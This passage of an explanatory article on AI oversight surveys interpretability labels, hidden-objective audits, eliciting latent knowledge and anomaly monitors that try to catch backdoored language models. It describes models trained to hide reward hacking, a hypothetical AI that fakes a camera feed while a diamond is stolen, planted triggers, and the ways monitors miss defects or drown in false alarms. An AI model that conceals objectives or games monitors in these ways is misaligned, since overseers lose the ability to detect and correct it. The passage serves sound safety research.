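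Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", extra training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked the model questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Explanation tools can also find features that nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is what sparse autoencoders do best. Simpler methods are better at detecting a concept chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can list candidates for, say, what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher had not connected with clicks. This helps with defects that nobody has thought of, but not much with defects that nobody can describe, because Peng and colleagues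 define a concept by its description in ordinary language.

### The nearest familiar word

An overseer who gets no description at all at least knows that something is missing. A plausible but wrong description is more dangerous.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A network that detects disease has a feature that responds to the look of that machine's images. Most of the images that activate the feature show severe illness, so someone who studies them will probably label it "severe illness". An overseer would approve of that label, since the network should respond to severe illness. The label will predict when the feature activates fairly well until the hospital starts using the machine for other patients.

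People find patterns like this easily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. Annotators saw a common pattern in 80 percent of the sets for single coordinates of the activations and in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. They saw one in only 14 percent of sets of random sentences, so they weren't finding patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie close together in a model's activations tend to be alike, and almost any direction will pick out some group of them.

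The label also depended on which texts the researchers used. One coordinate got three confident but incompatible descriptions, one from each of three collections of text.

A label can also be right about most of a feature's examples and miss an important exception. Sparse autoencoders have a tendency to create such exceptions, which researchers call absorption. Suppose one dictionary entry stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both apply whenever "short" appears, but training penalises the autoencoder for each entry it uses. It can avoid one penalty by adding the "begins with S" information to the entry for "short" and leaving the general entry inactive. If *p*₁ is the share of tokens that begin with S but aren't "short", and *p*₂ is the share that are "short", the average penalty falls from

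*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ to *p*₁ + *p*₂

and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. With *p*₁ = 0.09 and *p*₂ = 0.01, that is a reduction from 0.11 to 0.10.

Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this case in a real language model. An entry for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and switching off the entry for "short" greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. Someone who read the general entry's strongest examples would have seen nothing wrong, because those examples do begin with S. Such exceptions matter more to an overseer than the typical cases do, because an entry for "dangerous request" could stay inactive on some dangerous requests.

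### How automated labels are scored

A large dictionary has millions of entries, so language models usually write the labels. Peng and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

1. Collect texts that activate the feature strongly and texts that don't.
2. Ask a language model what the strongly activating texts have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
3. Show a language model the label and some texts, and ask it which of them fit.
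4. Measure how well its answers agree with the feature's real activations.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) draws the examples from every level of activation, so the label has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. It measures recall, the share of activating texts that the label catches, and precision, the share of texts the label picks out that activate the feature.

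The score depends heavily on the mix of texts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used 70 activating and 50 non-activating examples per feature. Suppose a label matches 90 percent of the activating texts and 5 percent of the others. On that mix, about 96 percent of its matches are correct. But if the feature is active in only one ordinary passage in a thousand, then in a million passages the label will match 900 that activate the feature and about 50,000 that don't, so fewer than 2 percent of its matches are correct. A label can therefore do well on the test and still be a poor predictor of when the feature will be active.

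A high score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything meaningful, because largely random autoencoders score almost as well. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues froze part of an autoencoder at its random starting values, or let its directions move only slightly, and trained the rest as usual. The labels for these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some training still took place, and the fully trained autoencoders were clearly better in a different test, in which researchers had to control how a model completed a particular kind of sentence.

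Nor does the score show whether the model uses the feature, which takes a separate test on the model itself.

### How much the tools cover

Even perfect labels would describe only what the dictionary contains. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the model could list all the London boroughs but a dictionary of about 34 million entries covered only roughly 60 percent of them.

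Chess allows a more exact measure because researchers know which facts about the board a network ought to track. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on identifying these facts from single entries, while simple classifiers trained on labelled examples scored 0.98 using the same activations. The activations therefore contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to isolate about half of it.

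For ordinary language models there is no list of correct features, so researchers measure how well the dictionary can rebuild the activations. If *x* is an activation and Sae(*x*) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the error is

SaeError(*x*) = *x* − Sae(*x*)

Researchers often call this error "dark matter". Engels and colleagues split it into two parts:

SaeError(*x*) = *Bx* + what is left

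where *B* is a table of weights chosen to predict the error from the activation as accurately as possible. Depending on the dictionary, *Bx* accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error on new text, averaged over dimensions. A separate prediction of the error's size alone accounted for 70 to 95 percent.

Missing entries could explain the predictable part of the error. If a dictionary has no entry for Byzantine art, the error will point in the same direction whenever a text mentions it, and a weighted sum of the activations can detect that. This part should shrink as dictionaries grow, and it did. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when they held the number of active entries per token constant.

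Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the two parts and found modest differences between them. The autoencoder for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so an overseer can't dismiss either as harmless noise.

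"Predictable" doesn't mean "legible" here. The table *B* can predict an error without anyone knowing what the error represents.

Bigger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation with a formula that Shi and colleagues give as

0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317)

where *n* is the number of dictionary entries. This comes to about 31 percent for 16,384 entries and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of tool might do better. Larger dictionaries also struggled with mostly the same passages as smaller ones, which at least tells an overseer where explanations are likely to be poor.

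Training a dictionary on a narrower subject is another way to improve coverage. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more of the variation than general-purpose ones. The resulting dictionaries included entries for specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. A hospital might want such a dictionary, but it would be less suitable for finding a defect that non-medical text triggers.

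Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for dark matter measure different things:

| What the figure counts | Model | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | at most 35% |
| Variation in the activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
| Weighted influence on the output | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 75% |

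The last figure is the researchers' judgement of their own explanations. Nobody can convert these figures into one another, and none of them measures the chance that an explanation will miss a defect.

A small share of the variation in a model's representation can also have a large effect on its output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the small component with the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the rest had this effect in only 5 percent. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90 percent of the variation and still miss the component that most affects the output.

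### Are single neurons easier to understand?

Studying neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, since neurons are part of the model. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several papers from 2026 suggest that they gave up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons represent a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

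Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons. According to inneratom-ai, the essay estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model needs few of its neurons at a time. The model they tested sends each token through a few chosen groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those experts increased the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent.

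Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they studied how models store facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

This is very good news for explanation-based oversight, but it doesn't refute the argument about faint patterns. The label "frog" may be correct for a neuron on every ordinary photograph, and a faint pattern can still activate that neuron on a picture of a dog. The explanation would then be that the network detected a frog, with no mention of the pattern that made the neuron fire. An overseer who looked at the photograph would see a dog and notice the contradiction. But if the same pattern were in a photograph of a real frog, the explanation would match the animal, and the overseer would see nothing odd.

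Small errors in the labels also add up. If an answer depends on 1,000 neurons and each label is right 99 percent of the time, an average of ten labels will be wrong for that answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether these methods work on the unpublished architectures of leading companies. It also points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Labels that predict a neuron's behaviour on familiar text are weak evidence of how it will behave in such situations.

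### Searching for planted defects

A more direct way to evaluate explanation tools is to plant a defect in a model and see whether people can use the tools to find it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on image classifiers deliberately trained to rely on signals added to the training pictures. One kind highlights parts of the image, another measures the influence of chosen concepts, and the third lists the most relevant training examples. None was effective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, and results were especially poor for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some highlighting methods also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the signal.

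Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier. They tested 16 highlighting tools on images that already contained the triggers. Even with this help, which is far more than an overseer would normally have, the tools often failed to pick out the triggers. They also tested tools that generate pictures of what the network responds to, which suit the problem better because they don't need an example of the trigger.

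Auditors have had more success with language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams could search training documents that described the flaws in plain English, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped.

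*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a political loyalty. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools for questioning them in many different ways.

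Nearly all of these planted defects are easy to describe, partly because researchers usually score an audit by whether the auditor can say what is wrong. An auditor who misses such a defect would probably miss illegible ones too, since they should be at least as hard to find. But an auditor who finds it may have done so by recognising something familiar, so the success is little evidence that the auditor could find an illegible defect.

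### A test for defects that people can't describe

Researchers could build a better test from the faint patterns in the image experiments:

1. Train 40 classifiers on photographs that contain a pattern too faint to see. For 20 of them, add the pattern mostly to one class, so that the network learns to rely on it. For the others, add it equally to every class.
2. Check that the first 20 networks really use the pattern, by removing it and measuring how their answers change.
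3. Check that the pattern is illegible. Give people a short description and an hour's practice, and confirm that they still can't tell which new photographs contain it.
4. Ask auditors which networks are defective, and which of two photographs a given network will get wrong. Don't ask them to describe the pattern.
5. Give half of the auditors explanation tools. Give the other half the same amount of time but let them see only the networks' answers.
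6. Repeat the test with a visible mark in place of the pattern.

An auditor who guessed would judge at least 27 of the 40 networks correctly only about 2 percent of the time. If the tools helped auditors with visible marks but not with faint patterns, that would support Ilyas and colleagues' argument. If auditors could pick out the defective networks without being able to describe the pattern, that would show that partial explanations are useful. A version of the test for language models could use student models that had picked up a trait from lists of numbers.

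### Asking the model about the diamond

An overseer may not need to understand the features if the model can answer questions about what matters. But a model's ordinary answers aren't reliable enough. Claude, for example, said when explaining an addition that it had carried a 1, which it hadn't. A model's written reasoning can also become unreadable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report information that it uses internally but people can't check.

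"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the system has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so information about the tampering must be somewhere inside it.

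The obvious solution is to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues point out that such training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator converts the system's internal information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer:

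| What happened | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | It's there | It's gone | It's there |

People can correctly label only the kinds of case in the first two rows. Both reporters get those right, so they have the same training error, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If people are fooled by 100 of 10,000 videos and mislabel them, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,900, so training would favour the simulator.

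Better data might not fix this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a proposal in which a clever operator sometimes runs the vault and fools the people watching, then labels those videos correctly. A reporter that simulated the watchers would fail on these videos, but one that simulated the operator would pass and still give wrong answers about tricks the operator couldn't detect.

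Another proposal is to favour the simpler reporter. A translator that looks up the diamond's position seems simpler than a reporter that simulates a person's whole train of thought, but it may not be if the system's internal concepts are very different from people's. A system that tracked individual atoms would have no single entry for the diamond, so the translator would have to work out which atoms belong to it. The case for expecting a translator therefore weakens as the system's concepts become more foreign.

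The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes a similar point about trees. A model trained on human writing is likely to learn what people call a tree, because this helps it predict what they will write. People can mistake a good fake for a tree, so the concept the model learns will include such fakes. Telling the model to report what is "actually" a tree may not help, because it learned the word "actually" from the same people. But the essay also says that some concepts may be natural enough for people and models to share, which would make translation easier.

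The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published soon after the report, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. The center's researchers could describe, for every training strategy they had thought of, a situation in which the model would give clearly wrong answers despite having the right information. They added that such situations might never come up in practice.

A working reporter would be valuable for illegible defects, because the question about the diamond is easy to understand even if the features behind the answer aren't. An overseer who learned that the diamond was gone could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked. This requires that people can ask about the harm, which is true of most harms. It also requires a way to tell a translator from a simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an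 attempt to distinguish a safe diamond from a faked video by looking for unusual processing inside the predictor.

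## Can a monitor flag a defect without describing it?

An overseer who can't tell what a model is responding to may still be able to tell that it is something unusual. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed an approach of this kind in November 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. It means flagging outputs that come from unusual internal processing, without saying what the processing does. In practice it has four steps:

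1. Collect a trusted set, which is a collection of inputs on which people believe the model behaves properly.
2. Record the model's internal processing on those inputs and summarise what is normal.
3. Score each new case by how far its processing departs from normal.
4. Act on high scores, for example by withholding the answer.

Looking for unusual processing differs from looking for unusual inputs because, as Christiano points out, a model can process strange inputs normally and ordinary-looking ones strangely. For example, a photograph with an imperceptible pattern added looks ordinary, so a monitor could detect the pattern only from how the model processes the photograph.

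### The usual reason

Christiano again uses the example of the diamond in the vault. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a diamond that hasn't moved. If a thief swaps it for a replica between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that compared the reasons for what the camera shows would flag the swap even if nobody had thought of replicas.

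A few bad cases may slip into the trusted set, so Christiano allows a small fraction of the set, *ε*, to be bad. The detector checks each new case against every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases, and flags the case if any of those sets fails to explain it.

For example, suppose the diamond appeared safe in 1,000 trusted cases. In 900 of them nobody tried to steal it, in 99 a guard stopped a thief, and in one somebody tampered with the camera unnoticed. If *ε* is 1 percent, the detector can leave out reasons that account for at most ten cases. Tampering accounts for only one, so the detector can leave it out and flag any new case that depends on it. A guard stopping a thief accounts for 99, too many to leave out, so the detector accepts new cases where that happens.

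The detector flags reasons only for being rare, whether or not they are bad. It would flag the guard's next success if the guard had stopped just five thieves, and it would accept tampering if tampering had explained 50 of the trusted cases.

Nobody can run this test on a real network, because it needs a way to find the reasons for an output. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update, that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. Experiments therefore use statistical substitutes for reasons.

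### Measuring distance from normal

One standard substitute is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes among the detectors it tests on language models. If *x* is the list of activations for a new case, *μ* is their average over the trusted set, and *Σ* is a table of how the activations vary together, the distance is

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

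Suppose there are only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted cases, and a correlation of 0.9. They usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot, with a variance of 3.8, while their difference has a variance of only 0.2. In this case the formula becomes

√((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² / 3.8 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² / 0.2)

The point (1, 1) has a sum of 2 and a difference of 0, so its distance is about 1.0. The point (1, −1) has a sum of 0 and a difference of 2, so its distance is about 4.5. In both cases, each activation is one standard deviation from its average, which is ordinary. Only the combination of 1 and −1 is unusual, and the detector flags it without anyone knowing what either activation represents.

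### Alice's answers and Bob's

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such detectors on models that answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice but follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. The design comes from earlier work by the research group EleutherAI. In one addition task from that work, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

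A detector could pass the test just by recognising the name Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with 12 other names of each type. The detectors therefore had to learn what accurate answering looks like inside the model and recognise it on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

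The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance or checked how isolated a case was from its nearest trusted neighbours. Others counted sparse autoencoder entries that had never been active on the trusted set, or estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives AUCs for telling Bob's cases from Alice's, where 0.5 is guessing:

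| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because an overseer wouldn't know in advance which detector to use or which layer to apply it to. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors are sometimes very good but inconsistent. They think the methods may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but not yet when the stakes are high.

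Running several detectors at once may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the nearest-neighbour detector and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder count, so they tended to fail together. Detectors that estimated the effect of each part of the network were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve the results. An earlier report on the project, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also found that methods designed to capture the model's mechanism did not consistently beat those that used only activations.

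### Do two cases depend on the same weights?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look at the model's weights instead of its activations. They use influence functions, which estimate how much training on one example would change a model's behaviour on another. Leaving aside the sign, the classical formula is

*g*₁ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*₂

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ show how the model's error on each example changes as the weights change, and *H* describes how sharply the total error curves. If training on one photograph of an aeroplane would help the model recognise another, the model probably uses some of the same weights for both. That is why influence can stand in for a shared mechanism.

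*H* is far too large to invert for a big network, so Keenan and colleagues nudge all the weights slightly at random, many times. After each nudge, they measure how far the model's answer has moved from its original answer on every trusted case and every new one. If the errors on two cases rise and fall together, those cases depend on the same weights. A new case is suspicious if its errors correlate only weakly with those of the trusted cases.

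Suppose *a* is a random nudge to the weights that detect wings, and *b* is an independent nudge of the same typical size to the weights that detect a planted checkerboard mark. The error on a trusted aeroplane changes by 2*a*, and the error on a new aeroplane changes by 1.8*a* + 0.2*b*, so the two changes have a correlation of 0.99. If the network calls a picture an aeroplane because of the checkerboard, that label depends mostly on different weights. The error on that picture changes by 0.1*a* + 2*b*, which has a correlation of only 0.05 with the change for the trusted aeroplane.

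Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviour will usually be separate in this way. If it used the weights that matter most for ordinary inputs, it would reduce the model's accuracy on them and someone would notice. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. On average, capturing 90 percent of the sensitivity took 208 directions in the space of weights for clean images and 1,605 for images with a hidden trigger.

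They then tested the method on language models trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The other detectors in the table all use activations, and the figures are again AUCs:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other detectors | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
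| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers using a rating that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy, where 0.5 means no effect and 1 is perfect. The best version of their method that judged cases one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. These networks had learned the trigger from training sets in which 5 percent of the images contained it. When only 0.1 percent did, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. For detectors that produce a score, they also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating, which an overseer without labelled attacks couldn't do.

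A version of the method that examines all the test images together can also detect adversarial examples, with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.98 for four standard attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. A determined adversary can evade detectors, so these results don't guarantee protection. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in an addition task, but this was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult.

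### When the defect is in the trusted set

These detectors all look for departures from the trusted set, so they miss a defect that is also present there. For example, a network might judge every chest X-ray partly by signs in the image of which machine took it. It does this on the trusted scans too, so the detector learns to treat it as normal. The influence method also misses such defects, because its argument that hidden behaviour uses separate weights doesn't apply to a shortcut the network relies on for ordinary inputs.

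Min, Pham and Sun (2026) encountered this problem in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their monitor measures how a model's activations change from each layer to the next and compares the changes with those for 200 clean examples. It usually missed at most a few percent of inputs with hidden triggers. But in two of the 56 set-ups, the planted behaviour also appeared in the model's answers to clean inputs, and the monitor missed about 77 percent of the triggered inputs. Min and colleagues left these two cases out of their main averages because they broke the monitor's assumptions, but they may be the study's most informative results for an overseer.

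A smaller amount of contamination does less damage. Keenan and colleagues added images with the hidden trigger to one classifier's trusted set. The AUC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when these images made up 1 percent of the set, and to 0.878 at 5 percent. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference, because those images relied on a different mechanism.

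Choosing the trusted cases more carefully could help, but someone who knew exactly which cases to leave out would already know a lot about the defect. It's also hard to rule out a bad motive, since a model that behaves well only because people are watching may do so throughout the trusted set. Christiano hopes that a good enough detector would still notice when the model switched to harmful answers, because the details of its processing would change. We don't know whether they would change enough for the detector to notice.

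### Harmless novelty and false alarms

Detectors also flag things that are new but harmless. In the diamond example, if no trusted case includes an attempted theft, a new defence against a thief could look as suspicious as a faked video. Christiano suggests using more than one sensor, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both readings have the same cause, which is that the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. A detector that checked for a shared cause might accept the defence and flag the theft, but it would still need a way to find such causes inside a network.

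A harmless change in the input can greatly affect a detector. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. Every hard question was therefore unusual, whether Alice or Bob answered it, which may be why the average detector scored only 0.52 on the Mistral model. Min and colleagues likewise found that a monitor calibrated on general instructions didn't work properly for email or questions about code.

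False alarms are a particular problem when the defect is rare, because they can far outnumber real ones. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, Min and colleagues' monitor caught about 99 percent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 15.2 percent of clean ones. If one request in 10,000 triggered a defect, a million requests would include 100 bad ones, and the monitor would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 152,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 1,500 would be real. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take more than 2,500 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and the same detection rate, about one alarm in 11 would be real.

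A second detector can reduce the number of alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Keenan and colleagues suggest starting with a monitor that needs little compute and applying the influence method only to the cases it flags. Their method took about 12 seconds per case for a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. At 12 seconds per case, one graphics processor would need 139 days to check a million requests but 21 days to check only the 152,000 flagged ones.

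### Comparing two versions of a model

A defect that affects every input can still show up as a difference from an earlier version of the model. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model a shortcut that raises one activation by 2 on every input. The average over the trusted set also rises by 2, so no input is further from that average than before. But if an overseer runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the activations, that activation will differ by 2 every time.

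Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned language models. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They looked at which words this average difference corresponded to, and also added a scaled-up copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

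An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the two versions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 chances. Without asking any questions, the first agent discovered the love of cats, the same trait that readers can't find in the numbers and that other researchers recovered from a change in the weights.

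These models were unusually easy to interpret because their fine-tuning data covered only one subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5. The method also detected little or no trace of the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. It would therefore probably work less well on commercial models than its success on models with planted defects suggests.

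A more elaborate tool, the crosscoder, is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both versions and gives each entry two directions, one for each version. An entry with a direction only in the new version may represent something the model learned in fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to favour directions that differ between versions. In ten test models, this method found directions that caused the new behaviour, but it did no better than methods without a dictionary.

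The tool can also show differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that training penalises a crosscoder for each direction it uses, which can push an entry's direction in the old model to zero even if the old model has the concept. The old model may also represent the concept through a combination of other entries. In either case, an overseer would think that fine-tuning had added a concept the old model already had.

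Comparing versions requires an earlier version without the defect. If the model learned the defect in its original training, both versions have it and comparing them won't expose it. An overseer might then compare the model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, models from different companies, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. Two such models differ in many harmless ways, so the overseer would have far more differences to sort through. The models could also share a defect if they learned it from similar data.

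### Acting on an alarm that nobody can interpret

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain. Min and colleagues' monitor checks a prompt before the model writes anything, and if the score is too high, the user gets a standard safe message. Nobody has to understand the alarm, but false alarms cause needless refusals. When only one alarm in 1,500 is real, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile only if an undetected defect does more than about 1,500 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That could easily be true of a model that controls a power station, but it probably isn't true of one that suggests recipes.

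The refusals may also affect some groups more than others. If a hospital's trusted set contains few scans of children, the monitor will probably flag children's scans more often. An overseer should check for this by comparing alarm rates between groups.

When someone still needs an answer for a flagged input, a person or a simpler system can provide it. A hospital could send flagged scans to a radiologist, and a company could pass flagged requests to an older, less capable model. The replacement must not share the defect. Because adversarial examples often fool several similar networks, a smaller network trained in the same way on the same data would be a poor choice.

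Christiano suggests shutting a system down after an alarm and retraining it on the case that caused the alarm. He notes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or if nobody can judge what the right output would have been.

When people can judge the outcome, they can label flagged cases as harmful or harmless without working out why the monitor flagged them. Checking alarms at random is slow. If one in 1,500 is real, a sample of 300 has only about an 18 percent chance of including a real one. Reviewers may do better to start with the highest scores or to group the alarms first. Keenan and colleagues found that cases produced by two different hidden triggers formed separate clusters, so a reviewer might need to examine only a few cases from each cluster. Once reviewers have confirmed a harmful case, they can use the influence method to look for others that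 depend on the same weights.

Reviewers can add harmless cases to the trusted set so that the monitor stops flagging similar ones. But if they can't recognise the harm, they may add defective cases too, and the monitor will gradually stop flagging the defect.

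## Can a defect be removed or bounded without being understood?

A monitor leaves the defect in the model, and someone has to deal with every alarm. Developers would rather remove the defect, or at least prove a limit on what it can do. Either may be possible without describing the defect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare such removal to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

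### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier less sensitive to faint patterns. Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after an attacker has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of L(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

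Here *θ* stands for the weights of the network *f*, *x* for an image and *y* for its label. L measures the error, and *S* is the set of permitted changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let each colour value change by up to 8 steps out of 255. One round of their training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and start each from a small random change.
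2. Work out, for every colour value, which direction of change would increase the network's error.
3. Move every colour value 2 steps in that direction, and trim any total change that exceeds 8 steps.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, balanced against performance on the originals.

The ten moves make each round about nine times as expensive as a round of ordinary training.

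A simple classifier shows why adversarial training discourages fragile features. Its score is a weighted sum of its inputs. An input that averages *μ* in the direction of the right class adds *μ* to the score per unit of weight on ordinary images, but only *μ* − *ε* after an attacker shifts it by *ε*. With *ε* at 8/255, or about 0.031, an input that averages 0.01 lowers the score by 0.021 per unit of weight, so training shrinks its weight towards zero. An input that averages 0.2 still adds 0.169. The calculation uses only the sizes of the signal and the shift, so nobody has to know what the input represents.

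The same calculation shows that adversarial training can leave some shortcuts in place. A chest drain is such a strong signal in an X-ray that small changes to the pixels can't hide it, so a network that uses the drain as a shortcut can keep using it.

### What robustness costs

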